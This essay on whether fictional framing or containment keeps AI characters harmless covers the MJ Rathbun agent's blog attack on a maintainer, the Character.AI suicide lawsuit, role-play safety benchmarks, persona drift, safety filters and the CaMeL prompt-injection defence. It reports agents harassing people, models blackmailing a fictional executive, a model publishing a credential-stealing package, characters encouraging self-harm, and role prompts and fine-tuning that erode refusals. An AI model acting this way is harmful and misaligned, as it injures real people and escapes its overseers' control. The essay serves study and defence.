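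The damage seems to have been limited. Shambaugh recognized the author as an AI agent, understood how such agents worked, and had time to draft a detailed reply the same day. He says the reply has worked for now, but doubts that the next targets will be as well prepared. Unlike a user who dislikes a chatbot's character and can end the conversation, Shambaugh could not avoid the harm by ignoring the agent, because other people were reading the page about him.

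### What the part explains

The persona matters much more in explaining why the model produced the post. The model's input described a brilliant programmer who does not back down, and then the rejection of his work because of what he was. An indignant public reply is a natural way to continue that story. Kutasov and colleagues similarly explained a model's blackmail of the fictional executive Kyle as the model falling back on stories about AI.

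Anthropic's researchers engineered the conflict with Kyle, but as far as anyone knows, nobody designed the dispute over matplotlib. A maintainer applied a routine policy, and the agent responded with a personal attack. One case cannot show how often agents do this, but if the operator's account is true, a model can produce such an attack from a mild persona and an ordinary setback.

Nobody can say which words in the file led to the attack. Anthropic could replay its own models' transcripts with a single line changed, but outsiders don't have this agent's full transcript and don't know which model wrote the attack, because the operator switched between several models from different companies. The unusual lines may not have been necessary. Before he had seen the file, Shambaugh suggested that OpenClaw's standard persona, which includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, might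 have been enough once the agent took on the role of a scientific programmer.

### Who answers for it

Shambaugh argues that exactly how autonomous the agent was hardly matters to the public. If the operator ordered the attack, people can now harass strangers anonymously and with little effort, and if he did not, agents can do it unprompted. A commenter on his second post disagreed, arguing that it matters a great deal who was behind the attack, because people can pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent software error.

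The operator is more to blame if he ordered the post, because that would make it a deliberate attack rather than the result of carelessness. But he was careless even by his own account. He gave the agent a website, told it to write often and to answer critics without consulting him, and checked nothing before it was published. If the agent wrote part of its own persona, he let it do that unsupervised too.

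In a GitHub comment, the agent gave an argument for excusing its operator. It wrote that a manager can retrain or dismiss a bad employee, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. Shambaugh found the comment confused, partly because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself. The argument is also wrong. An operator can remove an agent's ability to publish, require approval for its posts, or switch it off, which is more complete control than any manager has over an employee. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive.

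*No One to Blame* (2026) uses the incident to illustrate a framework for diagnosing how AI systems leave nobody accountable. The agent's operator was to blame, but nobody could find him. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw runs and stores its data on the user's own computer, without a central server. The operator also divided the work among several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

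Shambaugh contrasts this with the invented quotations. The Ars Technica reporter apologized under his own name, and readers knew whom to criticize. Shambaugh wants rules requiring agents to be identified as AI and traceable to their owners. The owners would be liable, and online platforms would have to enforce the rules. He doubts that safeguards at the large AI companies will be enough, because anyone can run an openly available model on a personal computer.

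## Companion chatbots, where the only channel is the reader

MJ Rathbun could attack Scott Shambaugh in public because its harness let it publish web pages. A companion chatbot usually has no tools. The model plays a friend, a lover or a film character, and the harness only shows its words to the user. Those words can affect the outside world only through what the user does after reading them.

Character.AI is one of the largest companion chatbot services. Its users create characters by writing a name, a description and other details, and can publish them for others to talk to. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026) reports an audience of more than 20 million people a month. According to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, active users spend an average of two hours a day talking to its chatbots.

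In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with its characters.

### What Garcia alleged

The case never went to trial, so no court tested the facts. The account below is Garcia's, as given in the most detailed official source, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The order takes her allegations as true, as a court must when deciding whether a lawsuit may go ahead.

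Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, but also to one that played a teacher and one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual, and the Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful to it.

Garcia says her son was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character and could not go a day without it. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

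In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character shortly before he died. The character's last replies continued the love story.

Garcia also objected to how the company had designed its characters. They hesitated with sounds such as "Uhm", and three dots appeared as if they were typing. Many insisted they were real people when users asked. The company displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but a user could see a character deny this on the same screen.

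The complaint claims that Sewell, like many children his age, was not mature enough to understand that Daenerys was not real. If so, the notice never led him to treat the chats as fiction. But the journal entry also fits a boy who knew he was writing to a program and loved it anyway. The Tech Justice Law Project, summarizing the complaint from Garcia's side, puts less weight on what he believed. It describes his death as the predictable result of months of manipulation by the app's characters.

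### The free-speech defence

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its characters' output is speech that its users have a First Amendment right to receive. It compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which courts already protect.

Precedent favored the company. In one case, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game's ideas were not a product for which she could sue the maker. Another court refused to extend product liability to the words and pictures of *Dungeons & Dragons*. These courts held that makers of fiction are generally not liable under product law for what its ideas lead someone to do, not that fiction has no effect on people.

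In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. In her view, the company had listed similar media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited a Supreme Court justice who had asked whether any human being has chosen to express a view when a social media platform lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

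Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, since Florida's strict liability rules apply only to products. She let Garcia bring product liability claims over defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and its human mannerisms, but not over ideas or expressions as such. Most of these defects belong to the harness and to the company's choices about who may use the app, and a printed romance has nothing comparable.

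The negligence claim survived because Garcia alleged that the company had created a foreseeable risk and could control it. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death.

FIRE, a free-speech group, considers the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. According to the Free Speech Center, the developers' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expects the ruling to encourage more lawsuits. He thinks they may eventually fail, but says they could also destroy the industry.

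The argument from precedent is serious, but a game or a film is much the same for everyone who buys it. A companion character answers one person, based on what that person has just disclosed. The answer could still be speech, as a private letter is. But because the software responds to what each user writes, the company could have built it to react when a child wrote something alarming, which the publisher of a novel cannot do.

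The higher courts never took up the question. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's model. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. CNA reports that Character.AI had reached preliminary settlements with five families by October 2026.

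### How a character can harm someone who knows it is artificial

Knowing that Daenerys is fictional protects a reader from some mistakes, such as travelling to meet her or expecting her to repay a loan. Other effects on the reader do not depend on believing that she exists.

One way companion chatbots can harm users is through attachment. Readers have always grown fond of fictional characters, but a novel ends and is the same for every reader. A companion character replies at any hour and uses what the user has told it. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A user may know that nobody is there and still cancel an evening with friends to keep the conversation going. Park and colleagues had warned that users could form such one-sided attachments even to the characters of Smallville, who spent most of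 their time talking to each other.

A character can also give advice, and a reader can follow it whoever it comes from. Suppose a character playing a doctor tells a user that it is safe to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. She knows that the doctor is invented and that language models have learned a great deal of medicine, so she may reasonably think the advice is sound. If she stops taking the tablets, her blood pressure rises just as it would if a real doctor had given the same advice. The court in Sewell's case noted that the complaint never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters held real licences.

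Encouragement need not contain any information. A student tells a chatbot playing her devoted boyfriend that she wants to leave university and stop speaking to her parents. A devoted boyfriend in a romance would probably take her side, so approval is a likely continuation of the text. She may hear it several times a day, and nobody else in the conversation objects. A human partner in a role-playing game can drop the part when the other player seems to mean what she says. The model has to detect from the text that the user is serious, and then its training or the harness has to make it respond differently.

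A notice cannot do much about any of this, because it only corrects a false belief about the character, and these users have no such belief. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, NDSS security conference, February 2026) calls general notices to treat everything as fiction "not very effective". The study did not test such notices. It relies on research into trigger warnings, which is related evidence at best and found that general warnings may not reduce distress and can increase anxiety beforehand.

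### The difficulty of proving cause

Most people who talk to these characters appear to treat them as entertainment. They write adventures, argue with historical figures or flirt with vampires. Some say that a character's company helps them when they are lonely. Wei and colleagues strongly criticize the platforms' safety, but they also say that fiction with only inoffensive characters would lack depth, and that they do not want to eliminate every unsafe conversation.

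The lawsuits involve a tiny fraction of users. According to CNA, families have alleged that Character.AI's chatbots contributed to the suicides of two children. Even a much larger number of deaths among users would not show that the chatbots had caused them. If ten in every 100,000 people died by suicide each year whether or not they used a chatbot (an invented figure), a service with 20 million users would have 2,000 suicides among them each year, even if its chatbots caused none.

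Comparing heavy users with light users would not show whether companion apps make people unhappy. If heavy users were unhappier, the app may have caused this, or they may have turned to it because they were already unhappy. Both could be true of the same person. Sewell's mood and schoolwork declined after he started using the app, which fits Garcia's account, but many teenagers develop anxiety at that age for other reasons. A convincing study would assign similar people to use a companion or not and follow them for months. It would need a very large number of participants to detect an effect on something as rare as suicide.

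But the small number of lawsuits is weak evidence that harm is rare. Neither Sewell's parents nor his therapist knew what he was doing in the app. If his family had never looked at the conversations, his death would not appear in any count of deaths linked to chatbots. A gateway like GQ's records every connection a bot attempts, but a chatbot company mostly can't see what a conversation does to its reader.

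In an individual case, the order of events and the content of the messages may still support a judgement about cause, and juries often make such judgements. Garcia's case might have produced one, but it settled, so her allegations remain unproven.

### Sixteen platforms and 5,000 questions

Researchers can measure what characters are likely to say much more easily than how their words affect people. Wei and colleagues tested 16 popular character platforms, including Character.AI. On each platform, they chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random. They divided 5,000 test questions among the characters in each group, 50 per character. The questions came from an existing test set and covered 16 kinds of unsafe content, such as fraud, manipulation and dangerous information. The team used the versions that the set's makers had made harder for a model to handle safely.

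The researchers asked each question in a new conversation. A separate language model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as unsafe. They also put the same questions to ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 17.7 per cent for the general-purpose models. Even the safest platform, LoveScape, gave unsafe answers to nearly 39 per cent, while none of the general-purpose models reached 25 per cent. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of the 16 platforms. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to 46 per cent of the questions about it.

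To find out which characters were less safe, the researchers subtracted each platform's average rate from the rate for each of its characters. They used a language model to label the characters' traits. The table gives the average difference for some of these traits.

| Trait of the character | Difference from the platform's average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Villain or member of a criminal group | more than +15 |
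| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +13 |
| The user's enemy | +8 |
| The user's lover | +7 |
| Dislikes the user | +5 |
| Likes the user | −2 |
| The user's friend | −4 |
| A child | −10 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −10 |

On a platform with an average of 65 per cent, a typical villain would therefore give unsafe answers to more than 80 per cent of the questions. The character's race made almost no difference. Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. This gives the platforms a commercial reason not to make their characters safer.

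We would expect most of these results if the model answers as its character would. A cruel character insults people, and a user who chose one may want that. The researchers are more concerned that villains and criminals also gave advice on fraud and other crimes. A workable method of fraud is just as useful to a reader when a fictional gangster explains it.

The result for lovers matters more for companion chatbots, because users choose these chatbots for affection rather than menace. The study cannot show that romance itself makes a character less safe. People who write lovers may also make them manipulative or selfish, or allow them to produce adult content, and each of these was associated with a higher rate.

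The study shows that the platforms' characters are far less likely than a general-purpose assistant to answer a dangerous question safely. It does not measure how many users come to harm. The 65 per cent figure does not describe ordinary conversation either, since few users ask 50 deliberately difficult questions about crime and manipulation. Because every question opened a new conversation, the study also did not examine what a character says after months of intimacy, which is what the Garcia case was about.

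The researchers' slides illustrate the platforms' dilemma with a user who tells Asuka, an abrasive character from a Japanese cartoon, that he feels suicidal. A standard refusal breaks character, and blocking the message leaves the user confused. An insult would fit the character but could be dangerous. Wei and colleagues propose that platforms label each character's safety and let users decide what they want. They trained a program that identified the less safe characters fairly well, although they made its task easier by excluding those in the middle of the range.

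Labels would help an adult who wants to avoid abuse, but they would do much less for someone who picked Asuka for fun in March and is in despair by June. It would be better for the harness to step outside the story and show him where to get help. Asuka could return later, so the platform would lose very little of the fiction.

### Limits on minors, and the sale of the company

Character.AI barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. This is a much stronger measure than a notice, because a child who cannot open a conversation cannot be harmed by it, but it depends on the company knowing which users are children.

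Lawsuits continued after the settlements. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued the company, Pennsylvania over chatbots that posed as doctors. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, passages from Kentucky's lawsuit that became public in October allege that in 2025 conversations, characters encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not get the characters to do this in his tests, but the company had added safety measures by then, so his tests are weak evidence about the earlier conversations.

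The Los Angeles Times reports that the lawsuits also prompted California's politicians to pass bills intended to make chatbots safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for replacing chatbot companies' voluntary commitments with a duty of care written into law.

The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed why that difference matters. Attorneys general from 40 states asked the court to protect young users in any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they considered the limits on minors incomplete and feared that a buyer could reverse them because no law or court order required them. They also worried about the stored conversations, in which children had written about their mental health and relationships.

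On 2 December the company named a buyer for the platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), its chief executive says the new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, and that the sale still needed a judge's approval. The next day, attorneys general who opposed the sale asked for another week before the hearing (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

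## What limits a language model's characters in place of an emulator's boundary

A theatre has nothing like an emulator's boundary, but actors can perform a murder without hurting anyone because the audience knows it is watching a play, the actor has no wish to kill anybody, the director can cut a dangerous scene, and the knife is blunt. Someone who thinks role-play is safe can point to similar precautions for a language model's characters. Users know they are reading fiction, developers train the model to behave well, filters check its output, and the harness limits its tools.

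The argument from precautions is better than the comparison with emulated malware because it does not assume that being simulated makes a character harmless. It depends on how well the precautions work. They would have to work very well to match an emulator, which confines a guest program's deletions to the disk image without needing to analyze what the program is doing.

### Words that everyone knows are fiction

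The philosopher J. L. Austin gave lectures in 1955, later published as *How to Do Things with Words*, about utterances that do something rather than describe something. A man who tells his neighbour "I promise to pay you back" takes on an obligation, but Austin held that the same words spoken by an actor in a play are "hollow or void" and create no obligation.

John Searle extended this to statements in his 1975 essay *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*. Someone who asserts something commits to its truth, and should believe it and be able to give evidence for it. A novelist writes sentences of the same form without these commitments, which Searle called pretending to assert. She is not lying, because conventions she shares with her readers suspend the usual rules.

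These conventions protect chatbot users too. If Mara, the fictional clerk who destroyed a ledger, promises a user a thousand pounds, the user has no claim on anyone. If a banker in a thriller says his bank has collapsed, a reader who knows the story is fiction won't move her savings.

But pretending usually involves doing something real. In Searle's example, children pretend to drive a stationary car by actually turning the steering wheel. This is safe because the car is not moving, but the same movements would steer it on a road. Mara's deletion of the ledger was similarly harmless until the user connected a file tool.

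Code that a character recites also works outside the story. If a fictional programmer dictates a program and the user runs it, the processor executes the same instructions as it would if they came from a technical manual. Likewise, a secret remains true when a character reveals it. If a chatbot playing a village gossip has access to an employee's medical file and mentions his diagnosis to a colleague, the colleague learns the real diagnosis. Searle noted that not everything in a novel is pretence. If Sherlock Holmes crossed London by an impossible route, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake about a real city.

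Austin also distinguished what people do in saying something, such as promising or warning, from what they bring about by saying it, such as frightening or persuading someone. A promise made within a story does not commit the speaker, but a ghost story can still frighten a reader who knows there is no ghost.

The convention also has to be shared, because a fictional frame, unlike an emulator, protects only people who recognize it, and only from mistakes that recognizing it would prevent. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, the model wrote that everything around it was simulated, but the security companies whose computers installed the package had not agreed to treat it as part of a simulation.

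### A character trained to behave well

When an actor plays a murderer, his own decency protects the audience. Developers try to give language models a similar safeguard, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this might work. On its account, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot selects one of the many characters the model can portray, the helpful Assistant, and refines its personality. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the system behaves.

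If this is right, what a model learns from training depends on what the training examples imply about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act. Similarly, models trained to slip insecure code into their answers sometimes became hostile in unrelated conversations, but this did not happen when the user prompts in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code.

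One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences persist when the model writes in another voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to complete the user's announcement of the result. It chose the side that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent. Across many variants of this test, the version of the model without the further training usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

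This is good evidence that training can influence more than the Assistant's lines. It does not show that the influence is strong enough to stop a harmful character. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

Models also seem to be bad at playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told leading models that they were expert actors and asked them to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model deducted points whenever a portrayal did not fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression.

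Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible because the traits the models portrayed worst are the ones that developers try to train away. However, the scores measure only how well the models acted, and a badly acted character can still produce harmful text. For example, a model might play a fraudster who shouts when he should charm his victim, yet still explain a fraud that works.

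### How firmly the trained character holds

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They asked each model the same 240 questions, both as itself and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default Assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how much it is behaving like the Assistant.

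One study found that training ties a model to the Assistant character only loosely. When the researchers asked harmful questions without assigning a role, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time. When they also assigned a role chosen to make the model comply, the rate rose to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent.

The models could also drift away from the Assistant without anyone trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in long conversations. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or editing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama was cautious at first but eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A trained character is a poor safeguard for a companion chatbot if it weakens when users confide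 in it.

The models gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than after playing an angel, although the two characters were about equally far from the Assistant. Distance from the Assistant therefore does not by itself make a character dangerous. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant's end of the axis.

Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the models in place. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the network and *v* is the Assistant Axis, the product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the model is towards the Assistant's end. They chose a minimum value, τ, and replaced *h* with

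*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

With a *v* of length one and a minimum of 5, the formula adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction if the model's value is 2 and changes nothing if it is 7. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the role-based prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

Like an emulator, the method applies the same arithmetic whatever the conversation is about. But it only makes harmful text less likely. Without it, the models gave harmful answers to at least 65 per cent of these prompts, so more than a quarter of the answers would still have been harmful with it. The three models were also much weaker than the leading commercial ones, which may hold their trained character better.

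Developers who want a more convincing character often train the model on that character's dialogue, a process called fine-tuning. This can remove some of the earlier safety training. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each for a different role, and measured how often they refused harmful requests.

| Version of the model | Harmful requests refused |
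|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 98.5% |
| Fine-tuned as Queen Catherine | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuned as Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Average of all 95 roles | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuned as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Fine-tuned as Freddy Krueger, a murderer in horror films | 23.5% |

*The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of villains' dialogue in a model's training data from none to half. As the share rose, the model's scores for avoiding offensive and biased content fell steadily, while its portrayal of characters improved. This fits the persona selection account, in which training a model to say what a villain would say makes it more like a villain.

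Part of the damage is avoidable. Zhao and colleagues identified the training examples most likely to weaken safety and penalized the model for departing from its original behaviour on them. Across ten roles, the refusal rate was 92.5 per cent with this method and 76.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, and the role-play was about as good. Tang and colleagues trained models to put more weight on safety when a question touched on a villain's particular interests. Their full method raised the average safety score from 0.55 to 0.65 on a Llama model, whose role-play improved slightly, and from 0.65 to 0.72 on a Mistral model, whose role-play became slightly worse.

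These experiments used small models, with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. They still show that having a model play a nastier character can weaken the disposition that was supposed to protect people from that character. In an emulator, a nastier program does not weaken the boundary unless it exploits a flaw.

One advantage of a trained character over an emulator's boundary is that it affects everything the model writes, including text that only affects the person reading it. A well-trained model may refuse to encourage a desperate user to do something harmful, even when it has no tools and nobody else is watching.

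### Filters that judge the output

Developers can also use a separate program to check a model's text and stop the output if necessary. This program does not have to play the model's character or follow its story.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote lists of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. It permitted explaining a school chemistry lesson, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers then used language models to generate many examples of both kinds and trained the filters on them. One filter checked the user's message. Another estimated, after each token of the reply, how likely the whole reply was to be harmful, and stopped the reply if the estimate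 passed a threshold.

In automated tests on chemical weapons, the filtered system refused more than 95 per cent of attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14 per cent without the filters. The filters also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that judges a reply together with the message it answers, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be dangerous as an answer to a particular question. Anthropic paid testers to look for methods that would make a model answer most of eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a serious failure if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five.

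| Filter | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of message and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Message and reply checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Quick check of everything, then a closer check of suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

These rates describe how hard it was for testers to discover a method, not how often a filter misses a harmful reply. Someone who has discovered a method can use it repeatedly. Two failures are too few to give a precise rate. The final version, which also uses the model's own activations, did better than all three. It refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower.

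These results make filters a serious safeguard against the worst requests that someone might disguise as fiction, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no such defence is perfect. A filter has to recognize what a passage means, which an emulator's disk code never has to do. When a poisoner in a crime story explains his method, the filter must judge whether the explanation is atmosphere or usable instructions. If it is too strict, it blocks legitimate fiction, and if it is too lenient, the instructions reach the reader.

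A filter also covers only the subjects its makers defined. These filters were for weapons, so they would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh. Developers could build a filter for personal attacks, but it would often need facts that are not in the text, such as whether a maintainer really rejected some code out of prejudice.

Even when a filter judges text correctly, the surrounding software has to act on that judgement. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent defeat of the filters was actually a fault in that software, which briefly kept sending text after a filter had flagged it. Filters also give no protection when developers leave them off, as Anthropic had in the exercises where Claude models attacked real companies.

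### Limits on what tools can do

A language model's harness can be built so that it cannot carry out a harmful action, whatever the model intends, just as a blunt knife keeps an actor from stabbing anyone. The simplest measure is to deny network access by default and allow only the connections a task needs. GQ's gateway did this for malware, and Anthropic and UK AISI have done it for their agents since the incidents of 2026.

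Narrow permissions apply the same principle to individual tools. The user in Mara's story could have let the file tool read the accounts but not delete them. The operating system would then have blocked the deletion. It would have needed to check only which program made the request and what that program was allowed to do, not whether Mara was a character.

Human approval is partly a limit on tools and partly a judgement of content. The harness can hold every email until a person approves it, but that person still has to notice what is wrong with the message. An office worker who approves 200 messages a day will probably stop reading them carefully, and the approval rule will then give much less protection than it appears to.

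All these measures make an agent less useful, just as containment made GQ's malware behave less realistically. Blocking an assistant from sending email prevents it from harassing people that way, but also from answering customers. This raises the question of whether a harness can allow useful actions and block harmful ones without judging the text.

### How CaMeL decides which data may reach which tool

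*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes such a harness. A prompt injection is text that an outsider places in an email, document or web page to make a model follow the outsider's instructions. The proposed system, CaMeL, divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the report he asked for. His address and the name of the report are in the notes from our last meeting." CaMeL handles the request as follows.

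1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds Bob's address and the report's name, fetches the report, and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs to find something in the notes, the interpreter passes them to the reading model. This model has no tools. It can only return the address and the name, and the interpreter labels both as coming from the notes.
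4. Before the interpreter sends the report, it checks the labels against a written policy. The policy might say that a document may go only to people who already have access to it, or to an address that the user typed.

If an outsider has replaced Bob's address in the notes with his own, the reading model returns the outsider's address, since nothing marks it as wrong. But the check fails because the outsider has no access to the report and the user did not type that address. The interpreter then stops or asks the user for approval.

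The interpreter never needs to analyze what the notes mean. An outsider could fill them with a story that casts the model reading them as a spy, and the model might play the part with conviction, but it still could not call a tool or add a step to the plan. This is very close to how an emulator confines a guest.

CaMeL's protection reduces the number of tasks it completes. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. It completed 77 per cent of them with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Some tasks fail because of CaMeL's design. For example, if a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the planning model cannot write the plan because it is not allowed to read the email.

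The guarantee also depends on the policy. If an administrator lets any document go to any address, CaMeL will send the report to the outsider, as VirtualBox let Ragnar Locker encrypt the disks that the ransomware's operators had shared. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so separating the two models does little to protect a user who asks for a spiteful character and permits it to publish web pages, although a policy could still require approval for every page.

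Of the precautions considered here, only limits on tools work like an emulator's boundary. Fictional conventions depend on the reader, the trained character on the model's disposition, and filters on a judgement of what the text means, so all three can fail through misunderstanding. A limit on tools depends on the structure of the system. Like an emulator, it can fail through a bad policy or a software flaw, but not because a character was persuasive.

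This protection does not cover how permitted text affects the person who reads it. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL is not meant to stop an attack that only makes the assistant summarize an email wrongly, because the false summary goes to the user, who is entitled to read it. The same gap would leave Kyle Johnson, the fictional executive whom models blackmailed in Anthropic's tests, open to threats. If his company used CaMeL to draft and send a reply to each of his emails, the reading model could write a threat based on what Kyle had written about his affair. A policy that lets people receive information they already have access to would allow the threat to reach him.

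A companion chatbot has no tools to limit. The operator can close the conversation altogether, as Character.AI did for teenagers, and this works without anyone judging what the character says. While the conversation stays open, the reader is protected only by her own understanding, the model's training and any filter the company uses, all of which are less certain.

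## Which effects stay inside a simulation and which pass out of it

An emulator and a limit on a language model's tools both protect people by restricting what a process can reach. If this restriction is what matters, harm should depend on what each process's output could reach, whether or not the process was simulated. The table compares the main cases. It counts every character a language model plays as simulated, as people do when they argue that characters are harmless because emulated malware is.

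| Case | Simulated? | What the output could reach | Who or what responded | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ransomware infection | No | The victim's disks | The victim's operating system | Files lost |
| Bots on GQ's physical PCs | No | Command servers, and imitations of other servers | Botnet servers and the laboratory's own machines | None reported |
| Bots on GQ's emulators and virtual machines | Yes | The same | The same | None reported |
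| Ragnar Locker in VirtualBox | Yes | The victim's real disks | The host's operating system | Files encrypted |
| Maze in a virtual machine | Yes | The victim's shared drives | Sophos's response team | No files encrypted |
| The inhabitants of Smallville | Yes | The game's records, and people watching | The game's software | None reported |
| "Alex" blackmailing Kyle Johnson | Yes | A transcript | The researchers and a grading model | None |
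| Claude Mythos 5 publishing a package | Yes | A public software registry | 15 real computers | Stolen credentials, access to a live database |
| MJ Rathbun's blog post | Yes | The open web | Readers | A public attack on a real man |
| The Daenerys character | Yes | One reader | Sewell Setzer | A death, with the character's part in it alleged but unproven |

The Ragnar Locker row refutes the claim that simulation always prevents harm, and the row for GQ's physical PCs shows that containment doesn't require simulation.

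In every case where harm is clearly established, the output reached a real machine or person that responded to it. Output that reached a real machine or person did not always cause harm, since people stopped the Maze attack in time.

The table compares cases chosen for their contrasts, not results from a controlled experiment, so the pattern may look tidier than it is. Companies also report break-ins far more often than uneventful role-play, so the proportion of harmful rows doesn't show how common harm is. Most of the rows differ in several ways at once. For example, the models that threatened Kyle and the one that published the package had different tasks and instructions.

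GQ comes closest to an experiment, because its gateway treated emulated, virtual and physical machines alike. But GQ included physical PCs because some malware would not run in a virtual machine, so the physical PCs may have run different samples from the other machines.

Explaining harmlessness by containment could also be circular, because if containment means that nothing harmful gets out, contained processes are harmless by definition. But we can test whether people can control a process's channels before they know what it will do. GQ is good evidence that they can do this for attack traffic, because its default rule stopped the Storm bots from attacking websites, which the analysts had not expected them to try. None of the cases provides similar evidence for text that a person reads.

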